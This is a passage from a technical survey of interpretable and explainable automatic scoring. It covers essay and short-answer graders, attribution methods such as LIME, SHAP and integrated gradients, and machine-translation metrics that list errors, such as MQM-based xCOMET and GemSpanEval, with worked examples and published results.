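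*Neural additive models* keep the addition but allow more complicated relationships between each feature and the grade. A separate small neural network processes each feature, and the model adds up their outputs. A graph can show what each network contributes for every value of its feature, so nobody has to read the networks themselves. Condor and Pardos (2024), in *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*, tried this on 1,313 answers in which middle-school students had to explain whether tapping a full glass of water makes a higher or lower note than tapping an empty one.

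Condor and Pardos took 34 phrases, such as "water is more dense", and 28 single words from the grading rubric. For each one, the system finds the most similar sequence of up to five words in the student's answer and uses the similarity of their embeddings as a feature. The additive model reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for logistic regression on the same features and 0.75 for DeBERTa, a black-box network. On five science questions from ASAP-SAS, the additive model reached 0.65, logistic regression 0.63 and DeBERTa 0.72.

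The graphs show exactly how each similarity affects the grade, but not whether the student understood the physics. One of the two most influential features was the word "higher", which made the top grade more likely. The empty glass does make the higher note, but a student who wrongly writes that the full glass sounds higher uses the same word. By Kim and colleagues' standards, such similarities are only weakly grounded. There are also 310 curves to read, one for each of the five grades for each of the 62 features.

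In another design, an LLM turns the rubric into questions and answers them for each essay, and an ordinary regression computes the score from the answers. This design doesn't use similarity values, but like AnalyticScore, it depends on how well the LLM answers.

### Extracting the evidence without computing the grade

A scorer can produce a readable record of an answer without calculating the grade from it. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses one LLM to record the parts of an answer that matter for the rubric and a second to assign the grade. The second LLM sees the record, the rubric and the original answer, and may depart from the record if it finds a mistake.

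In their example, students must draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastic and suggest two improvements. One student concludes that plastic B stretched the most and suggests stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first LLM records a valid conclusion and one improvement, the weight. The second gives 2 points out of 3, the rubric's score for a conclusion with one improvement.

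Suppose a teacher thinks that naming the plastic should count too. Under the rubric, a conclusion with two improvements earns 3. A simple rule could calculate that score, but AutoSCORE doesn't have one. The teacher can correct the record and run the second LLM again, but it might not return a 3. By Kim and colleagues' standards, the record is grounded but the grade is not traceable.

AutoSCORE does often make an LLM more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared it with asking the same LLM for a grade directly, on three ASAP-SAS questions and one set of essays. QWK rose in nine of twelve comparisons:

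| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| English | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

The gains were most consistent for English and the essays, where the rubric has four or five components. In biology, where the grader mainly counts correct items, both Llama models got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task may be too simple to benefit and that mistakes in the record may carry over into the grade. In the science records, the number of design improvements matched human annotations 72% of the time. They do not report how often the grade matched what the record implied, which a student relying on the record would need to know.

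*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Pearson, splits two broad writing traits into four *subtraits* each. The subtraits of "purpose and organization", for example, include the introduction and the conclusion. Four experts scored 225 middle-school texts, with two readings of each, and GPT-4o mini scored the subtraits without training examples.

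Splitting purpose and organization into four parts seems to have helped the experts agree with each other. Their QWK was only 0.34 for the whole trait, but between 0.49 and 0.68 for the parts. Splitting the other trait, "evidence and elaboration", made little difference. The LLM agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, with a QWK between 0.28 and 0.49 across the eight subtraits. For introductions, the QWK was 0.67 between two experts, but only 0.29 between the LLM and an expert. The LLM gave very similar scores each time it scored a text, so randomness doesn't explain the low agreement.

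GPT-4o mini also had to mark the passage that supported each score. It often marked too much, and when a text had no conclusion, it marked the whole text, while the experts marked nothing. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues do not yet consider the method suitable for high-stakes tests. They have not yet used the subtrait scores to compute the overall trait score, so the subtraits only add detail to the grade.

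### Checklists and reward models

Developers who evaluate language models often break a judgment into a checklist. *AutoChecklist* (2026) describes software in which an LLM writes yes/no questions about a text and another step answers them. The score is the share of questions answered "yes", optionally weighted by importance. Without weights, a text that passes four of five questions gets 0.80. If the failed question counts three times as much as each of the others, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Yes/no questions avoid AnalyticScore's trouble with partial matches, but they force a decision on every borderline case.

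In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), GPT-5-Mini marks each item as met, partly met or not met and has to quote a line from the text in support. A text that meets three of five items and partly meets a fourth scores 3.5/5. The quotations make positive marks quicker to check than AnalyticScore's labels, which come without any. They help less with items marked as not met, because confirming that something is missing means reading the whole text.

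A plain pass rate is easy to follow, but it counts a trivial item as much as an essential one and, unlike AnalyticScore, doesn't learn from human grades. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of LLM judges, describes a system called LLM-Rubric that combines a rubric with calibration networks fitted to individual people. The calibration may bring the scores closer to human ratings, but it puts a neural network between the readable answers and the final score.

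The same choice arises with *reward models*, which developers use to score replies when training language models. A developer can rate each reply on named qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and brevity, and add up the ratings with fixed weights. Anyone can then see whether a reply scored well because it was correct or because it was short. If a network computes new weights for every prompt, readers also need those weights to trace the score, and they may be unable to tell why the network produced them.

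### Has the opacity only moved?

AnalyticScore's labels are easier to check than a grade, although they still come from a black box, since a neural network reads the text in all of these designs. Checking a grade directly means weighing the whole answer against the whole rubric, whereas checking a label means judging a single claim. The formula then shows how much a mistake in that label affects the grade.

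The list of statements and their weights also need checking. The list contains only what many students said, so a student who makes a correct but unusual point may get no credit for it. When two statements usually occur together, regression can give one of them a negative weight even if it is true, and a student would lose credit for a correct statement. Because the list and the weights are readable, a test developer can find both problems before the exam is graded.

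The objection is stronger if the labels carry information beyond what their names describe. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traces the concepts in such models back to the input and finds that they do not correspond to anything meaningful in it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this extra information, called leakage, as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts. When a model has leakage, a human correction to a label can make the prediction worse, because it also replaces the hidden information.

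*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that leakage does not clearly make a model less interpretable when the list of concepts is incomplete. It argues that human experts also explain their judgments only in part, and that a partial explanation is still useful. In an exam appeal, however, the part left out may have decided the grade, which is Rudin's complaint about explanations added afterwards.

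Researchers could test AnalyticScore for leakage directly by having people label complete answers, fitting one regression to those labels and another to the LLM's labels, and comparing how well each predicts the human grades on new answers. If the LLM's labels predicted the grades clearly better, they would probably contain information beyond the statements. Kim and colleagues' data don't allow this comparison, because their annotators labelled separate pairs of answers and statements, not whole answers.

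Readable labels also protect students only if somebody checks them. Kim and colleagues warn that an interpretable scorer can create a "false sense of validity" when nobody audits it. Their annotators took 2.5 to 3.5 hours to label 150 pairs, or at least a minute per pair. At that rate, checking all 15 labels for one short answer would take 15 to 21 minutes, probably longer than grading the answer directly. A testing company could realistically check the labels in disputed cases and in a random sample. Checking a sample of 600 labels would take one person 10 to 14 hours, and the company could then publish the error rate for each statement.

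## The case for explaining an accurate model afterwards

A developer can take whichever scorer agrees best with people and work out the reasons for its scores afterwards, instead of building a scorer from readable parts. Explaining the scorer doesn't change it, so its accuracy stays the same. Many explanation methods also work on any scorer, so a developer who switches to a better one can keep the same method.

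Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make this case for classifiers in general. They point out that even a linear model, usually considered readable, is too much for anyone to take in when it has thousands of important weights. They also show that explanations can reveal faults that can't be seen from accuracy figures. One of their programs classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of the test messages right. An explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a quirk of that collection.

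Rudin objected that an explanation simpler than the black box must sometimes be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for *local fidelity*, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. A developer can measure how closely it matches, but a close match is not guaranteed.

Explaining a translation scorer afterwards could also find errors without anyone having marked errors for training, because a scorer that predicts the quality of whole sentences may have had to learn which words are wrong. This would be useful because marking errors is slow and people often disagree about them. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which annotators using the detailed MQM scheme had a kappa of only 0.25 to 0.34.

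### Removing words

One Romanian sentence in that shared task says that Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians on 20 August. The machine translated it as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." Suppose a scorer gives this translation 40 out of 100, and a developer wants to know how much "Austria" and "withdrawal" contributed to the score. The simplest methods delete words and score what remains. The scores below are invented.

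| Words kept (besides the other eight) | Score |
|---|---|
| "Austria" and "withdrawal" | 40 |
| "Austria" only | 60 |
| "withdrawal" only | 55 |
| Neither | 65 |

*Occlusion* removes one word at a time. Without "Austria", the score rises from 40 to 55, so the word's attribution is −15. "Withdrawal" gets −20 in the same way. These attributions add up to −35, but removing both words raises the score by only 25, so occlusion counts part of their effect twice.

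Occlusion can also miss errors completely. The scorer imagined earlier gave 25 to any translation containing a wrong word, so deleting either "I" or "Spanish" leaves the score at 25 because the other wrong word is still there. Both words therefore get an attribution of zero.

*LIME*, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the text with random words missing and scores each one. It then fits a linear model, which gives each word a fixed number of points, and chooses the points that minimise

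$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here z is one of the copies, f(z) is the scorer's score for it, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

If the weight is 1 for the full sentence, 0.5 for a copy with one word missing and 0.1 for the copy with both missing, the best linear model gives "Austria" −13 and "withdrawal" −18. Different weights would give different attributions, and the method doesn't determine which weights are right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random choice of copies as another source of uncertainty.

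*SHAP* uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players and the score as the winnings. The method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each word makes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

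N is the set of all n words, S is any group of words without word i, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Two words have only two possible orders. If "Austria" comes first, it lowers the score from 65 to 60, a change of −5. If it comes second, it lowers the score from 55 to 40, a change of −15. Its attribution is the average, −10. For "withdrawal" the two changes are −10 and −20, so its attribution is −15. The two attributions add up to −25, the difference between 65 and 40.

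Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions with three properties: they add up to the score, a missing word gets zero, and a word's attribution never falls when the scorer changes so that the word adds more to the score whichever other words are present. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula, so the weights no longer have to be chosen arbitrarily.

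The proof leaves open how to remove a word, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that this choice affects the result. A developer might delete the word, replace it with a blank or average over possible substitutes. Deleting "withdrawal" makes the sentence end in "in", and the score might fall because of the broken grammar instead of rising because the error is gone.

Computing exact Shapley values also requires scoring every combination of words. The ten-word translation has 1,024 combinations and a 50-word passage has more than a quadrillion, so developers estimate the values from a sample.

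### Looking inside the network

Other methods use the network's internal numbers, so the developer needs access to those numbers. A *gradient* measures how fast the score changes when one of the network's inputs changes slightly. Suppose the scorer computed 65 − 5a − 10w − 10aw, where the input a is 1 if "Austria" is present and 0 if it is absent, and w is the same for "withdrawal". This formula gives the four scores in the table. The gradient for "Austria" is −5 − 10w, which is −15 when both words are present.

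*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a blank input, to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the example, the gradient for "Austria" is −5 at the start, −10 halfway and −15 at the end, so the average is −10. Software approximates the integral in steps, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 50. Another method, *gradient times input*, needs less computation because it uses only the gradient at the real input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that this is the same as integrated gradients with a single step.

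| Method | "Austria" | "withdrawal" | Total (the real difference is −25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −15 | −20 | −35 |
| Gradient times input | −15 | −20 | −35 |
| LIME, with the weights above | −13 | −18 | −31 |
| SHAP | −10 | −15 | −25 |
| Integrated gradients | −10 | −15 | −25 |

All five methods attribute more of the score to "withdrawal" than to "Austria", but they agree this well only because the formula is so simple. In a real network, each word is represented by an embedding of hundreds of numbers, and a point halfway between a blank and "Austria" doesn't correspond to any word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant of integrated gradients that replaces the straight path between the two for this reason.

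*Attention* explanations use numbers that the network already computes. At each layer, the network updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from other words. The information from each word is a list of numbers called a *value vector*, and the attention weight sets how much of it goes into the mix. A large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing, so some researchers multiply the weight by the vector's length. For example, if "Serbian" has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5, and "withdrawal" has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2, the products are 0.3 and 0.6, so "withdrawal" ranks higher despite its smaller weight.

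*Alignment* explanations use embeddings to find, for each word of the translation, the most similar word in the source or the reference. If even that word is a poor match, the method treats this as a sign of an error. In metrics such as BERTScore, which compute the score by matching words, this explanation is one of the metric's own steps. Alignment would easily expose an invented word, but it might miss both errors in the example, because the Romanian has words for "Austrians" and "retreat" and the errors are in how the translation connects them.

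### The 2021 shared task

Fomicheva and colleagues ran the first competition to test such explanations on translation scorers, covering Estonian–English, Romanian–English, Russian–German and German–Chinese. For each translation, three or four people rated its quality on a slider and highlighted the words that explained their rating. A word counted as an error if most of them had highlighted it. In one example, all three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August", so only "withdrawal", "Austria" and "in" counted as errors.

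Six teams submitted a score for each translation and a number for each word, with higher numbers for words more likely to be errors. The organisers used three measures of how well the numbers matched the highlights. Suppose an explanation ranks "withdrawal" first, then "Austria", "20" and "in", and the other six words below them.

- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct word. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and only "in" and "20" are in the wrong order, so AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. Random guessing gives about 0.5.
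- **Average precision** goes down the ranking and notes, at each error, what share of the words so far are errors. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. This measure is stricter than AUC when errors are rare.
- **Recall at top K** looks at as many top-ranked words as there are errors. The top three contain two of the three errors, so recall is 0.67.

The organisers calculated each measure for every imperfect translation and averaged the results. The table shows selected results for the English words in Romanian–English, and each system's Pearson correlation with human ratings of whole sentences.

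| System | How it ranked the words | AUC | Average precision | Recall at top K | Sentence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Attention, trained on synthetic word labels | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| IST-Unbabel | Attention scaled by value vectors | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Gringham | Alignment in a similarity metric | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| HeyTUDa | Several gradient methods combined | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
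| Organisers' baseline | SHAP on a similarity metric | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Organisers' baseline | LIME on a trained scorer | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Random | Random numbers | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The results support explaining an accurate model afterwards. IST-Unbabel trained its scorer on sentence ratings alone, and its explanations still ranked an error above a correct word 88% of the time. When the organisers applied LIME to a scorer with the same sentence correlation of 0.90, its explanations did so only 63% of the time. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the scorers' accuracy. The two scorers were different networks, so the gap may not be due entirely to the explanation methods.

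Gringham's scorer was much less accurate than the one behind the LIME baseline, yet its explanations were far better. This counts against the advice to pick the most accurate scorer first and explain it later. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that HeyTUDa did poorly because it measured gradients at the network's first layer, where a word's representation doesn't yet reflect its context. For example, "Austria" is a valid English word, and a reader can tell it is wrong only from the rest of the sentence and the source.

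The best system, NICT-Kyoto, only partly supports the view, because its network learned from word labels, though nobody marked the errors by hand. The team machine-translated texts that already had human translations, compared the two versions, and labelled the words that didn't match as errors. Even IST-Unbabel may have needed a few labelled examples. According to Leiter and colleagues, its team kept only the parts of the attention mechanism that were best at detecting errors, and finding those presumably takes some examples with marked errors.

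The Russian–German and German–Chinese language pairs had no sentence ratings for training, and most explanations were worse for them. IST-Unbabel's AUC fell to 0.75 for Russian–German and 0.68 for German–Chinese. LIME's fell to 0.40 and 0.46, which is worse than random guessing.

### What the explanations showed about COMET

In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to metrics that use a reference translation. They compared COMET-22 with a similar metric, UniTE. COMET embeds the source, translation and reference separately and then combines the embeddings, while UniTE reads all three together. Their standard was the errors that experts had marked in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English translations of news and TED talks.

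The best explanation method depended on how the metric was built. Attention scaled by gradients worked best for UniTE, with an average AUC of 0.69, and alignment with the reference worked best for COMET, at 0.68. Gradients alone did worst for both, at 0.61 and 0.58. These figures are well below the best from 2021, perhaps partly because most of the translations were good and their errors minor. Recall at top K was about 0.35, so a user who checked the top-ranked words would have missed about two thirds of the marked words.

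Aligning COMET's translation words with the source instead of the reference lowered AUC to 0.61, and using both was no better than using the reference alone. Rei and colleagues conclude that metrics like COMET may make little use of the source in some cases. If so, a mistake in the reference could lead COMET to give a correct translation a lower score.

Rei and colleagues also planted serious errors in 2,610 correct Chinese–English translations. Invented content was the easiest error to locate from the explanations. COMET's explanations were less reliable for errors in negation, names and numbers than UniTE's. The researchers think this is because COMET encodes the texts separately, so "20" in one and "30" in the other may get very similar embeddings.

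When an explanation doesn't flag a wrong number, the fault may lie with the explanation method rather than the metric. The diagnosis is more convincing here because other researchers had changed names and numbers in translations and found the same weakness in COMET's scores. That direct test is also simpler, but it only finds weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

### Attribution for scorers since 2025

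Metrics trained on marked errors, such as XCOMET, are now the standard way to find wrong words in translations. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared XCOMET with signals from inside the translation system, which need no word labels. The best signal was how much a word's probability varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. On texts that six professionals had each corrected, its average precision was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for XCOMET when its confidence was taken into account and 0.17 for random guessing. Using one professional's edits to predict another's scored 0.28 on average.

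In that study, how widely the translation system spread its attention was no better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the 2021 results, which came from attention inside a trained scorer. Attention did well in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), which compared methods by feeding their word attributions into a French–English translation model as extra guidance. One way of adding them raised the model's BLEU score from 27.0 to 44.3 with attention, 37.5 with integrated gradients and 31.2 with a gradient-based form of SHAP.

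A more ambitious version of the approach explains essay scores in terms that teachers use. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained DeBERTa networks to grade pupils' writing on three tasks, with about 12,700 responses for each. Separate networks scored "expression" and "conventions" (grammar and mechanics). Their QWK with human graders ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89.

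Hemenway and Wolfe then measured 61 features of each response, such as clause length and vocabulary, and trained a *random forest*, a combination of 100 decision trees, to predict DeBERTa's score from them. They checked how well the forest imitated DeBERTa before interpreting it. The forest accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores on new responses. A simpler model built on six familiar groups of features was clearer but accounted for only 33% to 57%, so an explanation based on it would have described a poor imitation of DeBERTa.

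They used SHAP to find the features that most affected the forest's output. For expression, 90% to 95% of the importance among the top 15 features came from features that fit the rubric, compared with 12% to 18% for conventions. The most important feature in all six networks was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", also near the top, rises with the number of sentences up to five and then stays level.

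This suggests that DeBERTa may give pupils credit for grammar because they wrote more, which is what Madnani and Cahill warned about. Hemenway and Wolfe are careful not to conclude this. Their grammar features were crude, a single researcher decided which features fit the rubric, and SHAP explains the forest, not DeBERTa itself. A developer with only an accuracy figure would have no reason to suspect the problem, but one who has seen the explanation could test for it by adding a few correct but empty sentences to a sample of responses and checking whether the conventions score rises.

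The explanation describes how a scorer works in general, though, and a pupil who wants to know why one response got a low grade needs something more specific. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) explains individual scores by finding the sentences that mattered most. Its scorers rated teachers' feedback from 1 to 7, using transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. SHAP picked ten sentences for each fine-tuned network, and LLM judges picked the ten they rated most influential. The two lists typically shared only one or two sentences, and SHAP did better in tests of faithfulness.

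But the best scorer was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as giving every lesson the median rating. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a scorer would tell a teacher very little about their feedback, so the case for explaining a model afterwards depends on having an accurate one.

Researchers have also applied attribution to models that score AI output. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses SHAP to divide a reward model's single score for a reply among the reply's words, so that training can reward each word separately. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces an LLM judge's rating to connections inside the network. This may help a developer repair the judge, but it doesn't show the writer of the text what to revise.

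Attribution is easiest to use when the scorer already has readable parts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows that exact Shapley values take almost no computation for checklists on which a text must pass every item. If a text fails two of five items, either failure alone would have been enough to fail it, so each receives half the attribution and the other three items receive none.

### Whether a correct highlight is enough

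The translation tests all compare an explanation with the words that people marked, so they measure only whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Leiter and colleagues note that none of the methods they reviewed had specific tests of faithfulness for these metrics. Rei and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gradient-based explanations are faithful but do not test this for COMET or UniTE.

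Defenders can reply that a translator who corrects machine output only needs the highlight to be right. Even for this purpose, a highlight can't mark a word that the machine left out, such as a German article with no counterpart in the Russian source, unless it is placed on something in the source instead.

It is also uncertain how much correct highlights help. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals corrected translations from English into Italian or Dutch, some with highlights and some without. The highlights came from XCOMET, the translation system's own uncertainty, or words that earlier professionals had changed. None of the three kinds made the work consistently faster. Translators with highlights fixed 16% to 20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted, but there were only 13 such errors. Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find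 errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

A highlight that only has to be correct doesn't have to come from the scorer. A translation company could use the most accurate scorer for its scores and a separate program, trained on marked errors, for its highlights. That may well be the better product, but the highlights would not explain the scores, so the same arrangement would not help a student appealing a grade.

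## The case for metrics that list errors or write reasons

A professional reviewer who rates a translation usually marks the faulty words, notes how serious each fault is, and gives a score that the marks are meant to justify. Many researchers think an automatic scorer should do the same. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) note in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that a score alone can be difficult to interpret. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Prompts* that marked errors show developers what is going wrong and editors what to fix. Supporters also argue that a scorer that marks errors need not be less accurate, because the developer can still start from the strongest available network and train or prompt it to find errors.

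The scorer itself produces the list of errors, rather than a separate tool applied later. But the list explains the score only if the score depends on it, and in some of these metrics the score mostly doesn't. Much of the difference between the metrics comes from the two human rating schemes they imitate.

### MQM and Error Span Annotation

Annotators who use MQM never choose a score. They mark each error, give it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a number. Lavie and colleagues give the general rule as 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The version in Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, takes off only 0.1 for punctuation:

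$$\text{MQM} = -(5M + m + 0.1p)$$

M, m and p are the numbers of major, minor and punctuation errors, and a perfect translation scores 0.

Suppose an annotator scores the earlier example, in which "We don't speak Italian" became "I don't speak Spanish!", and marks "Spanish" as a major error, "I" as minor and the exclamation mark as a punctuation error. The score is −(5 + 1 + 0.1) = −6.1. A colleague who also considers "I" a major error would give −10.1. Anyone comparing their annotations can see that the 4-point difference comes from their disagreement about one word.

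The formula doesn't adjust for the length of the text, so long passages collect more penalties than short ones. WMT used to cap the penalty at 25 points, but *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has dropped the cap now that annotators rate whole paragraphs. The formula also counts five minor errors the same as one reversal of meaning, and it gives no extra credit to a translation that is better than correct.

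In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators also mark errors, as minor or major but without categories, and then set the score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. WMT's guidance describes 33 as "flawed" and 66 as "good". Marking the errors first is supposed to make annotators read carefully, but no rule connects the marks to the score. Two annotators could mark the same two words in "I don't speak Spanish!" with the same severity and still choose 25 and 50.

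Unlike the MQM formula, the slider does let raters allow for context. A wrong language name, for example, ruins a four-word sentence but may hardly matter in a long paragraph. Almaghout and colleagues also suspect that raters agree more when they enter a score directly, because the MQM weights may magnify small differences in what each person marks.

If a metric copies MQM in full, its score can be traced back to the errors it lists, though not necessarily any further. A metric that copies ESA makes two predictions, a set of marked words and a number. Even if both are excellent, a reader who corrects the marked words can't work out from them how to correct the number.

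### How the metrics work

xCOMET, which Guerreiro and colleagues published in 2024, combines the two approaches. It is a single network, available with 3.5 billion or 10.7 billion weights, that learned from human scores and from MQM annotations. For each piece of a word in the translation, it predicts whether the piece is correct or belongs to a minor, major or critical error, and neighbouring pieces with errors form a span. The same network also estimates the quality of the whole translation directly. When a reference is available, the final score is

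$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\hat{y}_{\text{src}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat{y}_{\text{ref}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat{y}_{\text{src+ref}} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\hat{y}_{\text{MQM}}$$

The network estimates the first three terms directly, each between 0 and 1, by comparing the translation with the source, the reference and both, respectively. Only the last term is calculated from the marked errors. It starts at 25, loses 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one, down to a minimum of zero, and is then divided by 25.

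Suppose xCOMET marks "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, and its direct estimates are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.35. The error-based score is (25 − 6)/25 = 0.76, and the final score is 0.43. If a reader deletes both errors, the error-based score rises to 1, but the final score rises only to 0.48, because seven ninths of the weight is on the direct estimates, which nobody can inspect.

GEMBA-MQM, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, needs no training. It prompts a general-purpose language model to list errors, using short MQM-style instructions that work for any language and a few worked examples. It then calculates the score from the errors' severities with ordinary arithmetic. A reader can therefore trace the score to the list, but nobody can follow how the language model decided that a word was wrong.

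Juraska and colleagues built GemSpanEval by fine-tuning Google's language model Gemma 3 27B on MQM annotations from past WMT campaigns. It writes each error as a structured record with the faulty words, a severity and a category. A program then has to find those words in the translation, but a simple search can match the wrong place. One of the paper's examples is a German product review that ends "im Büro mit Zimmerpflanzen oder im Urlaub" ("in the office with houseplants or on vacation"). If the model reports an error in the last "im", a simple search would stop at the "im" inside "Timer", near the start of the review.

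Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the error spans in one English–German test set occurred more than once in the text. So they trained the model to add the words on either side until the phrase is unique. Here one word on each side is enough, since "oder im Urlaub" appears only once. Asking a language model to locate errors by counting characters works badly. Almaghout and colleagues found that for every model they tested, at least 80% of the reported positions didn't match the words the model had quoted.

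GemSpanEval could produce an MQM score the same way GEMBA-MQM does, but in 2025 Google entered a separate black-box network, MetricX-25, in the contest for predicting scores. GemSpanEval's list of errors therefore did not explain MetricX-25's score.

Two other entries in 2025 used different methods to list errors. The translation company Phrase fine-tuned OpenAI models on about 100,000 of its own annotated passages to make AutoLQA, which produces complete MQM-style annotations. A team called AIP used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are *reasoning models* (language models that work through a problem before they answer). AIP prompted them to copy out the translation with numbered tags around each error. A pair of tags with nothing between them marks an omission.

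TASER also uses o3, but as a scorer. The model assesses a translation step by step, with or without a reference, and then gives it a score. No formula connects the assessment to the score, so TASER counts as an LLM judge with a rationale, and its score is not traceable even if the model's reasons are true.

Other scorers rate named aspects of a translation as well as its overall quality. In RATE, the human scheme that Popov and colleagues use, annotators score accuracy and fluency separately and mark the severity of each error on a five-point scale. The overall score depends only on the severities, so a reader can trace it to the marked errors. The accuracy and fluency scores provide extra information but don't affect it. A scheme that averaged the accuracy and fluency scores would be just as easy to follow, but each of those scores would itself be an unexplained judgment.

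*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a metric that uses GPT-4.1-mini to read each translation in three passes, then merges the results into one list of errors. The marked words, the score and a verdict on whether the translation is free of errors all come from that list. The marks have one small gap, because FACET leaves out inconsistencies across several places in the text, such as two names for the same thing, when they have no single position. A reader who has only the marks may therefore be unable to reproduce the score.

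### How well metrics found errors in 2025

A traceable score is only as good as the list behind it. In 2025 WMT tested the lists directly, by comparing the characters that each metric marked with the characters that a human annotator marked. *Precision* is the share of the metric's marked characters that the person also marked, and *recall* is the share of the person's that the metric marked. F1 combines the two:

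$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A metric got half credit for marking the right characters with the wrong severity. For most language pairs, Lavie and colleagues also scored a second human annotator against the first. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for some of the 16 language pairs.

| Language pair | GemSpanEval | AIP | AutoLQA | xCOMET (10.7B) | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
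| English–Maasai | 35.4 | 28.3 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 93.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 20.6 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 78.0 |
| English–Icelandic | 22.3 | 14.6 | 12.2 | 28.7 | 38.2 |
| English–Ukrainian | 4.1 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 36.9 |
| Czech–German | 10.0 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 35.0 |
| English–Japanese | 5.9 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| Average of all pairs | 13.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.6 | 47.5 |

Almaghout and colleagues summarize this as 9–13% for the best automatic systems and 47% for people. The human figure leaves out two language pairs that had no second annotator, and the 14 results that Lavie and colleagues list for individual pairs average 40.0, not 47.5.

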